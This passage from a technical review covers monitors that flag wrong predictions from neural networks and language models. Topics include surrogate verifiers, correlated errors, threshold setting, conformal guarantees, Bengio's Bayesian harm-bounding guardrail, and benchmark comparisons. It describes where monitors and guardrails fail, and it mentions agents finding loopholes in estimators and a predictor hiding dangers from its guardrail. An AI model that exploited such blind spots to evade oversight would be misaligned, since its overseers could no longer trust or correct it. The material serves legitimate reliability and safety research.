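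The verifier's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models on MMLU, compared with 0.59 for the uncertainty in the monitored model's own output. On grade-school mathematics problems the gain was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.62. Having the verifier solve those problems and comparing the two models' final answers worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 over the pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points. This requires the verifier to write out a whole solution, however, and a system that runs it on every question could consider using its answers instead of the monitored model's.

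On MMLU, same-size verifiers from a different developer worked as well as much stronger ones, but on TriviaQA, which asks for facts, stronger verifiers did better. Perplexity also failed there when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B, though the two models were about equally accurate. Its AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share. Perplexity can also penalize a correct answer that is worded unusually.

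### Confidence from the closed model's outputs alone

A user can score a closed model's answers by asking the same question several times. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) vary the prompt in ways that should not change the answer. They translate it into French and back, reorder or repeat sentences, or remove common words such as "the". They also sample several answers to the unchanged prompt and, for longer answers, check whether one part contradicts another. They then count the different meanings among the answers and measure how much the wording overlaps. They train logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 1,000 questions with known answers to turn these features into a probability that an answer is right.

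For GPT-4, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 on four sets of questions, and the best competing method on each set scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower. These figures are not comparable with the 0.70 for the mixture of GPT-4 and Llama 2, because the questions were different and required free-text answers instead of multiple choice. The grading was also lenient, since an answer counted as right if its word-overlap score with the reference exceeded 0.3.

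Pedapati and colleagues trained a confidence model on the answers of Llama-2-13b and found that it also worked for other language models. Applied unchanged to GPT-4, it had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.94. This makes sense if unstable answers are a sign of error in every model. A team could therefore collect labels on a cheap model and use them to monitor an expensive one, as long as the questions are of the same kind.

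The main drawback is the number of generations, which is five for each variation and more than 20 per question. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) used signals that need less computation, such as the share of four sampled answers that agreed and the length of the answers. Its score had an AUROC of 0.833, and 47 of the 50 answers with the highest confidence were right, compared with 62 of all 100. The result is promising but needs to be confirmed on new data, because there were only 100 questions for both training and testing.

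### Small models trained on a large model's record

If a team has a record of the large model's right and wrong answers, it can train a smaller language model to predict which answers are right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model judges its own answers better than another model does. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's 78.2%.

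Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the graded answers of eight models. It takes the question, the answer and the name of the model that answered, and returns a probability that the answer is right. For Llama3-70B's answers on MMLU, its AUROC was 0.849. When they asked Llama3-70B whether its own answers were right and used the probability of "yes", the AUROC was 0.584. The trained Qwen3-8B also worked for Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight models, with an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.861 for Qwen3-32B's own "yes" probability.

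The judge transferred less well to new questions than to new models. On TriviaQA, a judge trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the latter. Recalibrating it with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031.

*Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (2024) likewise reports that smaller, weaker models can predict with high accuracy whether a frontier model will give a factually correct answer.

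An outside judge may do so well mainly because models succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on the internal activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some probes predicted whether the model they read answered correctly, and others, the outside probes, predicted whether a different model did. Across all questions, both kinds did about equally well. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so an outside probe could do well by predicting the success of the model it read.

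Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The inside probes were now better by about 5% on factual questions but still had no advantage on mathematics. One explanation is that whether a model can recall a fact depends on its own training and leaves traces in its activations, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem shows up in the activations of any model that reads it. A surrogate is therefore least reliable on facts that only one model has learned.

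### Errors on questions that are easy for the surrogate

If a surrogate scores only its own answer, the monitor accepts any answer from the monitored model whenever the surrogate's confidence exceeds the threshold. The selective risk is then the monitored model's error rate on the questions where the surrogate is confident. Raising the threshold reduces the number of accepted questions but does not help find the errors among them.

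TruthfulQA, one of the 12 sets that Shrivastava and colleagues used, consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Models that have learned the same misconception from human text may all give the false answer with high confidence. When Llama 2's confidence was used to predict whether GPT-4's answers were correct, the AUROC on this set was about 0.54, the lowest for Llama 2 on any of the 12. GPT-4's own stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.665.

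A verifier that scores the monitored model's answer can avoid some of these errors, because it can flag the answer when the surrogate is confident in a different one. It still misses every error that both models make with confidence. A verifier therefore works best when the two models make different mistakes, unlike borrowed confidence, which works best when they struggle with the same questions.

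The evidence suggests that different models tend to make similar mistakes, which makes one less useful for monitoring another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are most alike among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as capability grows. Reading a model's activations instead of its text does not avoid the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the two approaches on 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using pairs of models that judged the same claims. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% with text to 9.1% with activations because the individual judgments were more accurate, but the remaining errors were at least as correlated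 as with text.

A surrogate much weaker than the monitored model also causes many false alarms. Suppose the monitored model is right on 95% of questions and the surrogate on 70%, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever their answers differ. Out of every hundred questions, the surrogate gets 30 wrong, and the monitored model gets at least 25 of those right, so there are at least 25 false alarms. Even if the monitor caught all five real errors, at most one alarm in six would flag a real error. Gorbett and Jana did not test this case, since none of their verifiers was less accurate than the model it checked.

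A surrogate's confidence also seems to predict errors less well as the capability gap between the two models grows. Llama 2's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.738 for its own answers, 0.708 for GPT-3.5's, 0.671 for Claude's and 0.657 for GPT-4's. A stronger model correctly answers many of the questions that are hard for the surrogate, so a low score from the surrogate is weaker evidence of an error.

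Training the surrogate on a record of errors appears to be the best remedy so far. The 8-billion-parameter judge from Xiao and colleagues still reached an AUROC near 0.85 when it monitored a model almost nine times its size. Such a judge can learn that a model often fails on a certain kind of question, even if the judge finds those questions easy. However, all of these experiments monitored models from 2025 or earlier, and an 8-billion-parameter model can answer many MMLU questions correctly. The results therefore don't show how well such a judge would work on problems it could not begin to solve. A team that uses a surrogate can at least estimate how often it is confident in a wrong answer on the team's own task, by having experts check a random sample of the answers for which the surrogate's confidence was highest.

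## How is the alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

Setting the threshold by Chow's rule requires calibrated scores and knowledge of how harmful an error is relative to a rejection. Most teams have neither, so they set it from data, usually by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate.

### Thresholds from false alarms

The team runs the monitored network on labeled validation data, keeps the correct predictions and sorts them by confidence. With 1,000 correct predictions and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the 51st lowest confidence score, so the monitor rejects the 50 predictions below it.

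Setting the threshold by its false-alarm rate is more reliable than setting it by the share of errors it catches, because an accurate network makes few errors on validation data. Suppose the network gets 20 of 2,000 images wrong and the monitor catches 16 of them. The detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. A false-alarm rate of 5% on the other 1,980 images is accurate to about one percentage point. Future errors may also differ greatly from those 20, because they may come from fog, a new camera or an object missing from the validation images. Ordinary inputs are easier to predict. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for language models that choose among fixed options. They set its drift detectors by simulating streams of ordinary inputs and allowing at most 5% of the streams to raise an alarm.

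A low false-alarm rate does not mean that most alarms are genuine. Take 10,000 predictions, of which 1% are wrong, and a monitor that catches 80% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| | Alarm | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right predictions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are genuine, about one in seven. If each alarm takes a minute to review, operators spend more than nine hours finding 80 errors, and they may start to dismiss alarms without looking. The monitor is still useful because it reduces the error rate among accepted predictions from 1% to 0.2%.

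If conditions get worse and the network errs on 10% of inputs, while the monitor's two rates stay the same, 800 of 1,250 alarms are genuine, but 2.3% of the accepted predictions are wrong, 11 times the earlier share. The team set the false-alarm rate correctly in both cases, but that rate does not determine what share of alarms are genuine or what share of accepted predictions are wrong.

When the fallback has limited capacity, the team can set the share of rejected cases directly, for example at 3% if that is all its reviewers can handle. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this the bounded-abstention model. It uses the term "bounded-improvement model" for setting a cap on the selective risk instead.

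### Capping the error rate among accepted predictions

Suppose a threshold accepts 300 validation predictions and all of them are right. As with the leaves of an uncertainty wrapper, this gives an upper bound on the error rate. With a true rate of 1%, such a run would have a probability of only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If *k* of *m* accepted predictions are wrong, the upper bound is the *b* that solves

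$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta,$$

where 1 − δ is the confidence. Three errors in 300 give a bound of 2.6% at 95% confidence, although the observed error rate is only 1%.

The calculation is valid for one threshold chosen beforehand. A team that tries hundreds of thresholds on the same data may pick one that looks good by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) solves this with a binary search. The algorithm sorts the predictions by confidence and tests a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the cap, it next tries a threshold that accepts more predictions, and otherwise one that accepts fewer. With 5,000 images this takes 13 steps, so each step may use only a thirteenth of the allowed failure probability δ.

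The correction requires little extra data. With δ = 0.001, a single test needs 688 accepted predictions without an error to establish a 1% cap on the error rate. With 13 tests, the requirement rises to 943.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of about 6.5%. They used the softmax score, set the threshold on about 5,000 images and tested it on another 5,000.

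| Cap on the error rate | Acceptance rate | Error rate among accepted test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

On ImageNet, a threshold set to cap the error rate on accepted images at 2% still accepted almost 60% of the images. A prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

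The method can use any score because it only counts errors. But if the score were unrelated to correctness, the error rate on CIFAR-10 would stay near 6.5% at every threshold, so the search would find no threshold that meets a 1% cap. The guarantee requires that the validation images and the images in use be independent draws from the same distribution.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of 90%:

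1. Set aside 999 labeled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the network's output fits the true label. *Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration* (2025) uses one minus the softmax probability of the true class.
3. Sort the *n* = 999 scores and take the one at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the allowed share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Here the rank is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.85.
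4. For a new input, return every class with a score of at most 0.85, which means a softmax probability of at least 0.15.

For the traffic sign with softmax outputs of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains the first two classes. A monitor built on these sets accepts a prediction only when the set contains exactly one class, so it would send this sign to the fallback.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard proof. The score of the new input's true class is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 gaps before, between and after the 999 calibration scores. In 900 of these gaps, it is below the 900th-lowest score, so the set contains the true class. If there are no ties, the chance that the set contains the true class is exactly 90%.

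The argument requires only exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not depend on the model being correct. However, a poor network produces larger sets. In the extreme case, the set includes every class, so it always contains the true one but gives no information about which it is.

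For a network that predicts a number, the score can be the size of the error. If the 900th smallest error is 3 meters, the interval is the predicted distance plus or minus 3 meters. This interval has the same width for every input, so a monitor cannot use the width to tell easy inputs from hard ones. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that starts from an existing uncertainty estimate, such as an error predictor's output, and widens or narrows it by a constant found on the calibration data. These intervals vary in width and keep the guarantee.

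A system can also use the set to choose an action, instead of to accept or reject an output. If a car chooses a speed that is safe for every distance in a 90% interval, the speed is safe at least 90% of the time. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) proves the same guarantee for any decision that the system checks against every value in the set.

### Sets that contain the truth and answers that are right

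A 90% guarantee can hold for the sets even when fewer than 90% of the single answers are right. Suppose that in a two-class task with 1,000 inputs, 600 get a set with both classes and 400 get a set with one. The sets contain the truth 900 times, as guaranteed. A set with both classes always contains the truth, so all 100 misses are among the 400 single answers, and only 75% of these are right. If the network were less certain and gave only 200 single answers, half of them could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

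The monitor accepts exactly these single answers, so its selective risk can be several times the 10% that the team thought it had set. To limit selective risk, the team has to bound it directly.

### Conformal risk control and Learn then Test

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the conformal argument from missed answers to other kinds of loss, in a method called conformal risk control. The loss must have a known maximum, and it must never increase as the threshold becomes stricter. If the maximum is 1, the method takes the most permissive threshold for which

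$$\frac{(\text{total loss on the } n \text{ calibration cases}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The added 1 allows for the worst outcome on the new case.

A monitor can count a loss of 1 whenever it accepts a wrong prediction. With 999 calibration cases and α = 1%, the threshold may be set so that the monitor accepts up to nine wrong predictions among those cases. The guarantee limits accepted errors as a share of all inputs, the quantity Traub and colleagues also use in their measure. If the monitor accepts only half of the inputs, the error rate among the accepted ones can be 2%.

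Selective risk itself does not fit, because it can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. In the earlier example of ten predictions, it rose from 14% with seven accepted to 25% with four.

Learn then Test, from the same group, has no such restriction. It treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. Saeed and colleagues used it to cap selective risk at 10% with 90% confidence. They chose candidate thresholds on one half of their calibration data and tested them on the other half, from the strictest to the most permissive. A threshold passed if the upper bound on its selective risk, computed with Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula, was below 10%. Testing stopped at the first failure, and the monitor used the last threshold that had passed.

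Suppose the first three candidates give these results:

| Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 5% | pass |
| 150 | 5 | 3.3% | 6% | pass |
| 200 | 16 | 8% | 11% | fail |

The monitor uses the second threshold. The third has an observed error rate under 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. Because the thresholds are tested in a fixed order, each test can use the full δ. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the cap only if the first such threshold passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

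The fixed order can also end the search too early. The strictest threshold is tested first and accepts the fewest cases, so one unlucky error can make it fail. This happened to Saeed and colleagues in one of six runs with a cap of 5%, although later thresholds would have passed. In four other runs, no threshold passed on the 400 test cases, so the monitor rejected everything, which satisfies any cap. Similarly, Ray (2026) notes in *What Can Be Enforced?* that conformal certificates for AI agents' tool calls may hold only because the guardrail blocks every call.

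### Guarantees that hold only on average over inputs

The conformal guarantee is an average over all inputs. Suppose 90% of a car's images are taken in daytime, and the prediction sets contain the truth for 95% of daytime images but only 45% of nighttime images. The overall figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds but is of little use at night. Caps on selective risk are also averages.

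Ideally, the sets would contain the truth 90% of the time for each particular input. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this is generally impossible. An exact image almost never occurs twice, so the calibration data don't show how often the network is right on it, and a method that assumes nothing about the distribution would have to allow for every answer. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed that it is hardly easier to reach 90% in every possible subgroup that makes up at least 5% of inputs. A method can guarantee this by missing at most 0.5% of all inputs, since even if all the misses fall in one subgroup, they are at most a tenth of it. Barber and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can do much better.

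If engineers name the groups beforehand, such as day and night, they can calibrate separately for each one, giving it its own threshold and guarantee. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) generalizes this approach. It treats the ordinary conformal threshold as a regression with only a constant term, then adds terms for the relevant groups or conditions, which may overlap. Neither method provides a guarantee for a group that engineers did not specify.

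### Small calibration sets

Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer cases per group. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts stress in an aircraft. Engineers want a guarantee for each region of the structure, but the simulations are expensive and some regions have few data points.

Another average hidden in the conformal guarantee then starts to matter. The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets, and a team has only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how the coverage, the share of future sets that contain the truth, varies from one calibration set to another. If the scores have no ties, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(*n* + 1) and α(*n* + 1), which has the variance

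$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}.$$

For a target of 90%, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points when each set has 999 cases and 3 points when each has 99. With 99 cases, about one calibration set in 17 gives coverage below 85%, and just under half give coverage below 90%.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues therefore propose a guarantee for the specific predictor a team builds. The team chooses a higher rank, so that coverage reaches the target with a stated probability. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage with 99 cases, it has to take the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. With 999 cases, it would take roughly the 915th instead of the 900th, so the adjustment is proportionally smaller when there are more data.

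High targets also need more data. With fewer than nine cases, the rank for a 90% target is larger than the number of scores, and the method must return every class. A target of 99.9% requires at least 999 cases.

### When the inputs change

Exchangeability fails when the inputs in use differ from the calibration data. If engineers know how the two differ, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. For dependent data such as time series, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves that coverage falls below the target by at most a slack term, which is small if the dependence between observations fades quickly enough as they get further apart.

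Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method for unknown changes in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. The system learns the true answer after each prediction and adjusts the allowed share of misses:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where err is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 10% and a step size γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the allowed share by 0.9 percentage points and makes the next set larger. Each hit raises it by 0.1 points, so nine hits cancel one miss. Over 10,000 predictions, the share of misses is sure to be within one point of 10%, whatever happens to the inputs.

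This guarantee also concerns an average, here taken over time. Just after a change, the prediction sets may miss the true answer many times in a row, and the method may make up for it later with very large sets. The method also needs the true answers. A car can measure the distance to an obstacle a moment after predicting it, but if a monitor sends doubtful images to a person, the true answers are known mainly for the images it rejected. Someone would also have to check a sample of the accepted images.

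Saeed and colleagues tested how well thresholds work without such feedback. They set the thresholds for a 10% error rate, using ordinary data and two other tasks, then applied them to nine changed settings, such as new topics, unbalanced classes and reordered options. The table gives averages over the nine settings for two Qwen3 language models.

| Confidence score and threshold rule | Accepted, 0.6 billion parameters | Errors among them | Accepted, 4 billion parameters | Errors among them |
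|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, conformal set with one answer | 53.6% | 24.5% | 73.8% | 12.1% |
| Softmax score, Learn then Test | 43.4% | 16.0% | 55.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained error predictor, Learn then Test | 37.9% | 6.4% | 55.8% | 4.8% |

The first two rows use the same score, so the difference between them comes from the threshold rule, and it is in the direction expected from the two-class example. The error predictor helped even more on the smaller model. It takes into account the number of options and the gap between the top two, and Saeed and colleagues think a single threshold on the softmax score does not carry over between tasks with 4 options and tasks with 77. Despite the low averages, over 27 tests (nine settings, each with three training runs), the error predictor exceeded the 10% cap 5 times on the smaller model and 3 times on the larger one.

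On two of the new topics, the smaller model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even on the 5% of answers it was most confident about. No threshold on such a confidence score can bring the error rate down to 10%. Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data do not cover.

The monitor can also cause a shift. When a guardrail blocks an agent's action, the agent tries something else, and its next proposals may be unlike any in the calibration data. Ray therefore argues that scores collected without the guardrail may not show how often it will miss once it is switched on.

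### When the model changes

A guarantee can also stop holding even if the inputs stay the same. Companies often change how they run a language model after calibration, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantization) or by changing the temperature, the number that divides the logits before the softmax. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured the effect on eight small language models at three levels of precision and four temperatures. One of the settings combined 4-bit weights with a temperature of 0.5, and the target was 90%.

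On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard exam questions, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration had used the same settings. With thresholds from the other eleven combinations of settings, the average was 63.9%, and it was 50.8% when only the worst combination for each model was counted. On common-sense questions the average fell less, from 91.2% to 82.7%. The effect also differed between models on the same data, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting it.

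In the traffic sign example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, which changes the softmax outputs from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the cut-off stays at 0.15, the set shrinks from two classes to one, so the monitor accepts a prediction that it used to reject, even though the network itself is unchanged.

A team that knows the new settings can recalibrate. If the settings vary and the monitor has no access to them, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each combination of settings and using the most cautious threshold. This restored the target in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. Pooling the calibration data from all combinations did not restore the target, and the average on MMLU-Pro was 68.6%.

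### A bound on harm from competing theories

All these methods count errors in a sample. Nobody can collect a sample of the catastrophes that an AI agent might cause, and its developers would want to block the first one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead derives a bound on the probability of harm from theories about the world. A theory is a complete probabilistic model that predicts observations and gives the probability that an action will cause harm. Bayes' rule assigns each theory a posterior probability, as it does for sets of weights in a Bayesian neural network.

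Bengio and colleagues base their guardrail on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, because the average predicted harm across all theories can be too low when the true theory has only a small share of the posterior. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose posterior is at least a share *c* of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. The guardrail blocks an action if the probability of harm is above the limit under any of the theories kept.

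Suppose there are three theories with equal prior probabilities:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% |
| B | 0.3 | 2% |
| C | 0.1 | 50% |

The average probability of harm is 6.2%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% would allow the action. With *c* = 0.05, all three theories stay in the set and the bound is 50%, so the guardrail blocks the action. With *c* = 0.2, theory C is excluded and the bound is 2%.

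The choice of *c* determines how reliable the bound is. Bengio and colleagues rely on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrive. If *c* is smaller than that product, the true theory stays in the set, and the real probability of harm is at most the largest probability of harm under any theory in the set. In the example the prior is one third, so the bound holds with a probability of about 85% for *c* = 0.05, but only 40% for *c* = 0.2. This result applies even if the data are dependent and shift over time. They also prove a simpler bound for independent data from a single distribution, which holds once there are enough data, but they do not say how much is enough.

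The central assumption is that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. The proofs also assume that the posteriors are exact and that harm is defined so that each theory can assign it a probability. A long list makes the guardrail overly cautious, because each theory has a small prior and *c* must be even smaller.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and an explosion killed it if a reward exceeded a limit. There were 1,024 candidate theories, so a bound that holds with 90% probability needs a *c* below 0.0001. With *c* close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when *c* was close to one, because the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as the simple average,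 sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The experiment does not show that the cautious version is worth its extra computation. Even when the risk of each action is limited, the risk over a whole episode can be high. If 25 actions each carry an independent 10% chance of harm, the chance of harm during the episode is 93%.

The paper lists six open problems, including how to compute the posteriors for realistic theories, how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into a probability, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in an imperfect estimator.

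*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI that could fill this role. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate was too high. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a research organization in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue formally that training is unlikely to produce a version of Scientist AI that hides dangers from its own guardrail. They bound that probability by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, and how much training can increase that share. They argue that the first is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which few predictors would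 make by chance. They expect the second to be small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They have not measured either number. The guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the training data give no reason to expect. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing power. The stage of the design that separates facts from what people claim exists only as a list of requirements.

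LawZero still says on its website that it expects Scientist AI to provide the guardrail, and Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the system is still being built.

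## Which monitors catch the most errors on fixed test sets?

Even with a correctly set threshold, a monitor performs poorly if its confidence score ranks errors badly. Researchers compare these scores by running many monitors on the same labeled images. The large comparisons since 2021 broadly show that no method is best in every setting, and that the plain softmax score, which needs no extra computation, is hard to beat on the kinds of input a network was trained for.

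### Four image tasks and the S-score

In 2021, Weiss and Tonella compared softmax scores, MC dropout and ensembles on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet. They trained 153 networks for the first three tasks, most of them ensemble members, and used eight existing networks for ImageNet. They tested every monitor on ordinary and corrupted images, after setting its threshold to allow false alarms on 1%, 5% or 10% of correct predictions on ordinary validation images.

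To rank the monitors, they defined the S-score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on accepted inputs *a* and the acceptance rate *r*:

$$S = \frac{2ar}{a + r}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a monitor can't get a high score by accepting only a few easy inputs.

Without a monitor, the network read 74% of the corrupted digits correctly. With the 10% threshold, accuracy on accepted digits rose above 95% for most monitors, but they accepted only about half of the digits. The softmax monitor accepted 48%, and the network read 96% of those correctly. The monitor therefore caught about 93% of the errors, but it also rejected about 38% of the correct predictions, almost four times the 10% Weiss and Tonella had aimed for.

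Its S-score was 0.64, compared with 0.85 for the same network without a monitor. As in the example with ten predictions, the S-score favors accepting everything, so it is useful only for comparing monitors with similar false-alarm rates.

In 2022, Weiss and Tonella repeated the experiments with 246 networks and added variational networks. The table gives average ranks by S-score over three tasks, ordinary and corrupted images, and three thresholds. A lower rank is better.

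| Monitor | 2021, of 11 monitors | 2022, of 15 monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 5.14 | 6.22 |
| MC dropout, mean softmax | 6.36 | 6.92 |
| Ensemble, mean softmax | 6.17 | 6.31 |
| Ensemble, variation ratio | 3.94 | 2.83 |
| Variational network, mean softmax | not tested | 12.28 |

Weiss and Tonella concluded that ensembles were the best monitors overall and that the softmax score was a good compromise when computing power is limited. Ensembles led only with the variation ratio, the share of members that disagree with the overall prediction. With mean softmax, they ranked slightly behind a single network's softmax score in both years.

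Part of the variation ratio's lead seems to come from looser thresholds. The ratio takes only as many values as the ensemble has members, so a threshold can't match a chosen false-alarm rate exactly. On ordinary digits in 2021, the threshold meant to reject 10% of correct predictions rejected only about 4%. On corrupted digits, the variation ratio accepted 65% of the inputs with 91% accuracy, while the ensemble's mean softmax accepted 46% with 96% accuracy. The variation ratio has the higher S-score, 0.76 to 0.63, but about 6% of all corrupted digits were accepted and misclassified with it, compared with 2% with mean softmax. Under Chow's rule, which weighs rejections against errors, the variation ratio is the better choice only if a rejection is more than about a fifth as bad as an error.

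Ensembles also make fewer errors than single networks even without monitoring. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble classified 86% of the images correctly and the single network 82%. For both ensembles and MC dropout, about 20 samples gave nearly the same accuracy on accepted inputs as a much larger number. The variation ratio may need more samples because its values are coarse.

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, compared eight algorithms on a test bed the size of ImageNet, using both familiar and unfamiliar classes. They also found that ensembles of ordinary classifiers performed best, together with MIMO, a method that trains one network to behave like several.

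### Outlier detection and error detection

Error detection, outlier detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation developed as separate research fields. Researchers in all four aim to keep a classifier's mistakes from causing harm, but each field has used its own tests, so methods from different fields have rarely been compared. Jaeger and colleagues object most strongly to the tests for outlier detectors, which score a detector on how well it separates unusual images from ordinary ones, whether or not the classifier gets them right.

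They illustrate the problem with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. If it correctly labels an ape of a breed that was not in its training data, a monitor scored on outlier detection would get credit for rejecting the answer. If it mistakes an ordinary bear for an ape, the monitor would get credit for accepting the error. It is also unclear which images should count as outliers. A photograph of a meerkat belongs to neither class, but nobody can say exactly how much blur turns a photograph of a bear into an outlier. It is clearer whether the classifier was right, at least when the image has a correct label.

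Jaeger and colleagues therefore tested methods from all four fields on the same task of finding the classifier's errors. They used six image collections and several kinds of shift: corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all acceptance rates. The table gives some of their results in percent, and lower is better. The first three columns of numbers are for convolutional networks, and the last two are for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

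| Test images | Softmax | MC dropout, mean softmax | ConfidNet | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 |
| Wildlife photographs, shifted | 7.0 | 6.6 | 14.4 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| Tissue slides, shifted | 14.3 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9 | 26.9 | 29.0 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
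| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 31.2 | 31.1 | 32.1 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 53.3 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The softmax score, with or without MC dropout, was best or close to best on nearly all tests without new classes. ConfidNet, the error predictor trained on the classifier's own record, did better on the tissue slides but much worse on the wildlife photographs. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, was useful mainly for new classes. It did better when the new classes came from CIFAR-10 and when a classifier for house numbers received ordinary photographs (4.9 against 5.3), but it was not best on every test with new classes, as the last row shows.

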